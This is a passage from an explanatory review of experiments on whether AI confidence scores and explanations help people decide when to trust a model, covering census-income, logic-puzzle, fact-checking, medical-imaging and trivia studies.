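With $t = 1$ and $C_e = 10$, the threshold falls from 90% to 85% if the radiologist is wrong 5% of the time, and to 60% if the radiologist is wrong 30% of the time.

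Two scans with the same confidence can call for different decisions, because radiologists may misread one kind of scan more often than the other. Suppose the classifier has 69% confidence in its labels for a blurred scan and for a clear scan from an unfamiliar machine. Acting on either label has an expected cost of 3.1. If radiologists misread 30% of such blurred scans, referring the blurred scan has an expected cost of 4, so the hospital should act on the label. If they misread 5% of clear scans from the new machine, referring the clear scan has an expected cost of 1.5, so the hospital should refer it.

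Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful in practice because aleatoric uncertainty often affects the person as well as the classifier, while epistemic uncertainty may affect only the classifier. This difference also helps explain why better confidence scores don't always lead to better decisions in experiments.

### Why the rule has no use for a heat map

The rule requires a probability and two costs, and a feature attribution provides none of them. In the chest X-ray study by Zhang, Lam and colleagues, the heat maps for 8 false alarms looked like those for correct detections. A doctor who saw one of these maps would have no reason to raise or lower $p$.

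An explanation can still change a person's estimate of $p$. A heat map that highlights text in the margin would give a doctor good reason to doubt the label. But to apply the 90% threshold, the doctor would need to know how often labels with such maps are right, which can be measured only on cases where the correct label is known. Explanations could also help a person find the right answer without estimating the AI's reliability. Researchers have run experiments to test whether explanations help people in these ways.

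In most of the experiments, the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question and both kinds of error are equally bad, the person should generally go with whichever of them is more likely to be right on that case. To do this, the person needs good estimates of the AI's accuracy and their own.

### Better-placed trust without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment on this comparison, in which 72 online workers predicted from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first practised on 20 cases with feedback. For each of 40 more cases, they made a prediction, received help from a model and then chose a final answer. They earned 5 cents for each correct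 answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, for example "correct 8 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated. They also chose equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants would see many low-confidence predictions.

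Without the scores, participants chose the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence, but with the scores, they chose it much more often when confidence was above 80%. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to use the model's answer before seeing it. Confidence scores therefore helped people trust the model more when it was more reliable.

But their final answers were no more accurate. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the model's confidence was low, the cases were hard for people too, so rejecting its predictions didn't help. Participants rarely disagreed with the model when its confidence was high, so there were few answers to correct. In terms of the extended rule, $e$ was high in the cases where $p$ was low.

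The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding the most important fact, marital status, from the model. This made little difference, perhaps because the model's accuracy on test data fell only from 84% to 83%.

In a second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a confidence score. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had thought a chart with no dominant bar might warn people that a prediction was uncertain. Participants could also have worked out the model's confidence by comparing the total lengths of the bars for and against a high income, because Shapley values add up to the model's output. But they followed the model about equally often at every level of confidence, as people with no extra information had done, and their accuracy didn't improve. With only nine people in each group compared, the experiment could easily have missed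 a modest benefit.

### Help for people who are unsure

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, adapted the same task for 112 online workers to test whether confidence and explanations work better together. They raised the salary threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. They also chose cases so that the person and the model were each sure in half of them, in all four combinations. The model was right on 75% of the cases. Each participant saw one of four displays:

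- the prediction alone
- the prediction and its confidence
- both of these and the model's recall for each class, meaning the share of that class it correctly identifies
- all of this information and two charts of Shapley values, one for the case and one for the model as a whole.

Participants' final accuracy was significantly above the model's 75% with each of the three displays that included confidence, but not with the prediction alone. Explanations were not needed for this result. However, the displays are hard to compare because participants who saw the two fuller ones were already more accurate before they received any help, and the help did not significantly improve their accuracy.

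Accuracy improved most clearly when the person was unsure and the model was sure, as one would expect if people follow whoever is more likely to be right. This improvement was significant with every display except the one that added recall. When both were sure, accuracy fell slightly, but the drop was significant only for people who saw explanations. Papantonis and Belle suggest that explanations combined with high confidence made these participants rely on the model a little too much.

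Participants' own confidence affected their reported reliance on the model more than the model's confidence did. They reported relying on the model 7.8% less when they were sure of their own answer, but only 2.4% more when the model was sure of its prediction. This is reasonable if people are good judges of their own answers. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found a correlation of 0.48 between participants' confidence and their accuracy at each level of confidence. AI advice made participants slightly more confident, but adding explanations had no detectable further effect.

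Explanations did improve understanding in the salary experiment. At the end, participants answered nine questions about the model, such as which feature mattered most and what change would reverse a prediction. Those who had seen explanations scored higher and felt they understood the model better. An engineer looking for faults or an applicant wondering why they were refused might value that understanding even if it doesn't improve the decision.

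Papantonis and Belle also describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people and the AI were about equally accurate alone. When people saw the AI's prediction and confidence, the joint decisions were more accurate than the decisions either made alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further.

### When the confidence label is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a real AI system, and made it right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people without advice had been right on about 26%.

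The researchers called a label calibrated when right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice came with low confidence. They used calibrated labels on 8 puzzles, reversed the labels on 7, and used medium confidence on the remaining 5.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels but by only 2 points on those with reversed labels. People who had answered correctly were more likely to abandon their answer when the advice was wrong but confident, and people who had answered incorrectly often kept their answer when the advice was right but unconfident. The researchers' score for the tendency to reject correct advice was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with reversed ones.

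The 18-point difference is an extreme case. Calibration normally describes many answers together, and a calibrated system that reports 90% confidence is still wrong one time in ten. Fregosi and colleagues instead sorted single answers by whether the confidence label pointed the right way. Their result shows how strongly people respond to such a label, but not how much a hospital would gain by reducing a calibration error from 10 points to 5. The two groups also contained different puzzles, shown to everyone in the same order, so the puzzles may explain part of the difference.

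Participants partly noticed when the labels were unreliable. They rated the advice's usefulness at 2.21 out of 4 when the labels were calibrated and 2.09 when they were reversed. But the level of confidence affected these ratings more, which averaged 2.48 for confident advice and 1.87 for unconfident advice.

Fregosi and colleagues cite a finding by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that people can make better decisions when an AI system appears more confident than it should be. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight. However, a system that exaggerates its confidence would also do so when it is wrong, and Chow's rule would then give the wrong answer.

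### What readers infer from a language model's explanation

People who use language models usually see an explanation in words and no confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read such explanations for 40 answers each and judge how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

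The researchers compared these judgements with the models' token probabilities, which participants did not see. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error between the participants and the model. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Model | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
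| Calibration error | Readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Calibration error | Readers, wording matched to confidence | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |
| AUROC | Model | 75.1% | 74.6% | 78.1% |
| AUROC | Readers, ordinary explanations | 58.9% | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| AUROC | Readers, wording matched to confidence | 69.4% | 65.2% | 68.9% |

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5, 14 for PaLM 2 and only 2 for GPT-4o. The discrimination gap was between 14 and 19 points for all three. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated how many answers were right. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

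The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of confidence, which made the set harder for the models than usual. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. People who trust every answer would therefore appear less overconfident on ordinary questions.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Confidence rose with each increase in length, but readers' AUROC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may encourage this problem, since people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

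Statements of doubt worked much better. Readers were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". To estimate the effect of matching the phrase to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75% and "sure" above 75%. Readers' calibration and AUROC improved for all three models.

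This was a simulation, because no participant used a system that always matched its words to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the average result across all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

The participants given multiple-choice questions also chose their own answers after seeing the model's. Matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help people who had no better answer of their own. It could have helped if they had been able to refer the question to an expert.

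### Explaining the uncertainty to people

A system can explain why it is uncertain as well as report a number. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 208 people who checked factual claims. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

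| What participants saw | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| The same, with an explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| The same, with an explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In each group, participants used right verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

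One likely reason is that the documents mattered more than anything the AI wrote. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other source. Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. Explanations seem to have partly replaced reading the evidence, without making the decisions noticeably better or worse.

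The percentage also did not indicate whether a verdict was correct, because the researchers had balanced the eight claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants nevertheless used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Balancing the claims separates the effect of certainty from that of accuracy, but it means that even a perfect explanation of the certainty score could not have helped people use it to find errors.

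Chow's rule also could not use the percentage as a probability. Warren and colleagues had calculated it from the entropy of the model's output. In one example, the AI labeled a claim false with 31% certainty. A system that picks the likelier of two verdicts must give that verdict a probability of at least 50%, so the 31% was not the probability that the claim was false.

An uncertainty score can also mislead medical experts. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's label and uncertainty score. The model mislabeled six of the images, and the experts agreed with the wrong label in 12 of their 30 responses to those six.

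The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent overreliance. But three of the six wrong labels had low uncertainty, so for half of the responses the score gave the expert a reason to accept a mistake. The result therefore reflects both the experts' overreliance and the score's errors.

The experts then saw a heat map of the uncertainty. The method tries to rebuild the image from the network's internal features and highlights the parts it rebuilds badly and that matter most to the prediction. After seeing the maps, experts tended to become more confident in right labels and less confident in wrong labels with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong labels with low uncertainty, and in four responses the expert became more confident in a wrong label. These experts said the map matched their own sources of doubt.

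The study was small and had no comparison group. It recorded how the maps changed the experts' confidence, but not whether they would have made a better diagnosis. The mixed result for wrong labels with low uncertainty fits the objection that explaining a bad estimate can't correct it.

### Where explanations helped

Some studies do find that people decide better with explanations. Lai and Tan, whose work Zhang, Liao and Bellamy discuss, asked people to detect deception. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people working alone were right 51% of the time. Explanations made people accept the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions improved. Because the AI was so much more accurate, anything that persuaded people to follow it would help on average, so the result doesn't show that explanations help people recognize the AI's mistakes.

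Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalyzed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications. They compared explanations of individual predictions with summaries of the model's general behavior, such as rules. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that a person would decide correctly, and an explanation of the individual prediction raised them by 46% compared with a summary. But on a yes-or-no question, deciding correctly when the AI is right means agreeing with it, so explanations that were merely more persuasive would produce the same result.

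Cau and Spano found that when the AI was wrong and unsure, the effect of explaining the individual prediction depended on a person's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Explanations led people low in this trait to copy fewer wrong answers and people high in it to copy more. An average over both groups could therefore show no effect even if explanations changed many decisions. The difference between the groups needs to be confirmed in another study, because the finding comes from only 133 decisions and is only just statistically significant.

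Explanations can also help people who know enough to check them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. Other people built 16 of these systems, using various language models. For some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then chose a final answer together.

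The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI answer was right 59% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 78% if a team had always picked the better of its two AI systems. Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where this could happen.

Confidence scores helped little, and they were close to useless for telling who was right when the players and the AI disagreed. In one game, after a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-colored top hat, an AI system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. The scores were also hard to compare because different developers had built the systems, so 90% from one could mean something different from 90% from another.

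Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and teams that saw them abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, an AI system that was 95% confident agreed with a team's answer, and another that was 80% confident gave a different one. The players preferred the second system's explanation because it cited the question, and they changed to its answer, which was right.

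Quotations could also make players trust an answer more than they should. Coherent reasoning was a good sign that an answer was right, but players responded more to surface features such as quotations and words shared with the question. The study also cannot prove that the citations caused the better choices, because players chose freely which explanations to believe and an AI system may cite clues more often when its answer is right.

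The results differ partly because people can check some explanations but not others. A trivia player can compare a cited clue with the question, and a fact-checker can compare a cited sentence with the document. Someone who reads that age added 12 points to a predicted chance of high income has nothing to compare the figure with. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) similarly report that visual explanations helped people decide better than either they or the classifier did alone, but that hard-to-understand explanations may cause misplaced trust.

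Experience with a system can help people too. On other questions in the tournament, an AI system could answer without its team's approval unless the team had muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their system than they would have by leaving it on. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the best moment, so teams often lost points before they stopped trusting a bad system. In a hospital, doctors could learn this way only if they found out which labels were wrong.

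### People and unfamiliar inputs

Most of these experiments don't test confidence scores on unfamiliar inputs, where the scores are least reliable. Both census experiments used held-back cases from the same data as the training cases. The medical experts saw images from the collection the model had trained on. Wang and colleagues did test their uncertainty score on images from other sources, but didn't show the experts those images. In the logic puzzles, a script gave the advice, so there was no model to which an input could be unfamiliar.

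The trivia tournament came closer to testing out-of-distribution inputs, because its questions were written to exploit known weaknesses of AI systems. Many of them also seemed easier for people than for AI, so the teams had something to add. But difficult questions are not necessarily unlike a language model's training data, so the test was not a direct one.

The dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues did use such inputs, but its participants saw no confidence scores and could tell for themselves that the labels were wrong.

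People who learn to use confidence on familiar cases could be misled when the source of the inputs changes. In the first census experiment, it was sensible to follow the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, because its scores were well calibrated. A doctor who formed the same habit would probably keep it when scans began to arrive from a new machine. In the chest X-ray study by Zhang, Lam and colleagues, one network averaged 83% confidence on its wrong answers about collapsed lungs at the new hospital, high enough for that doctor to accept many of them.
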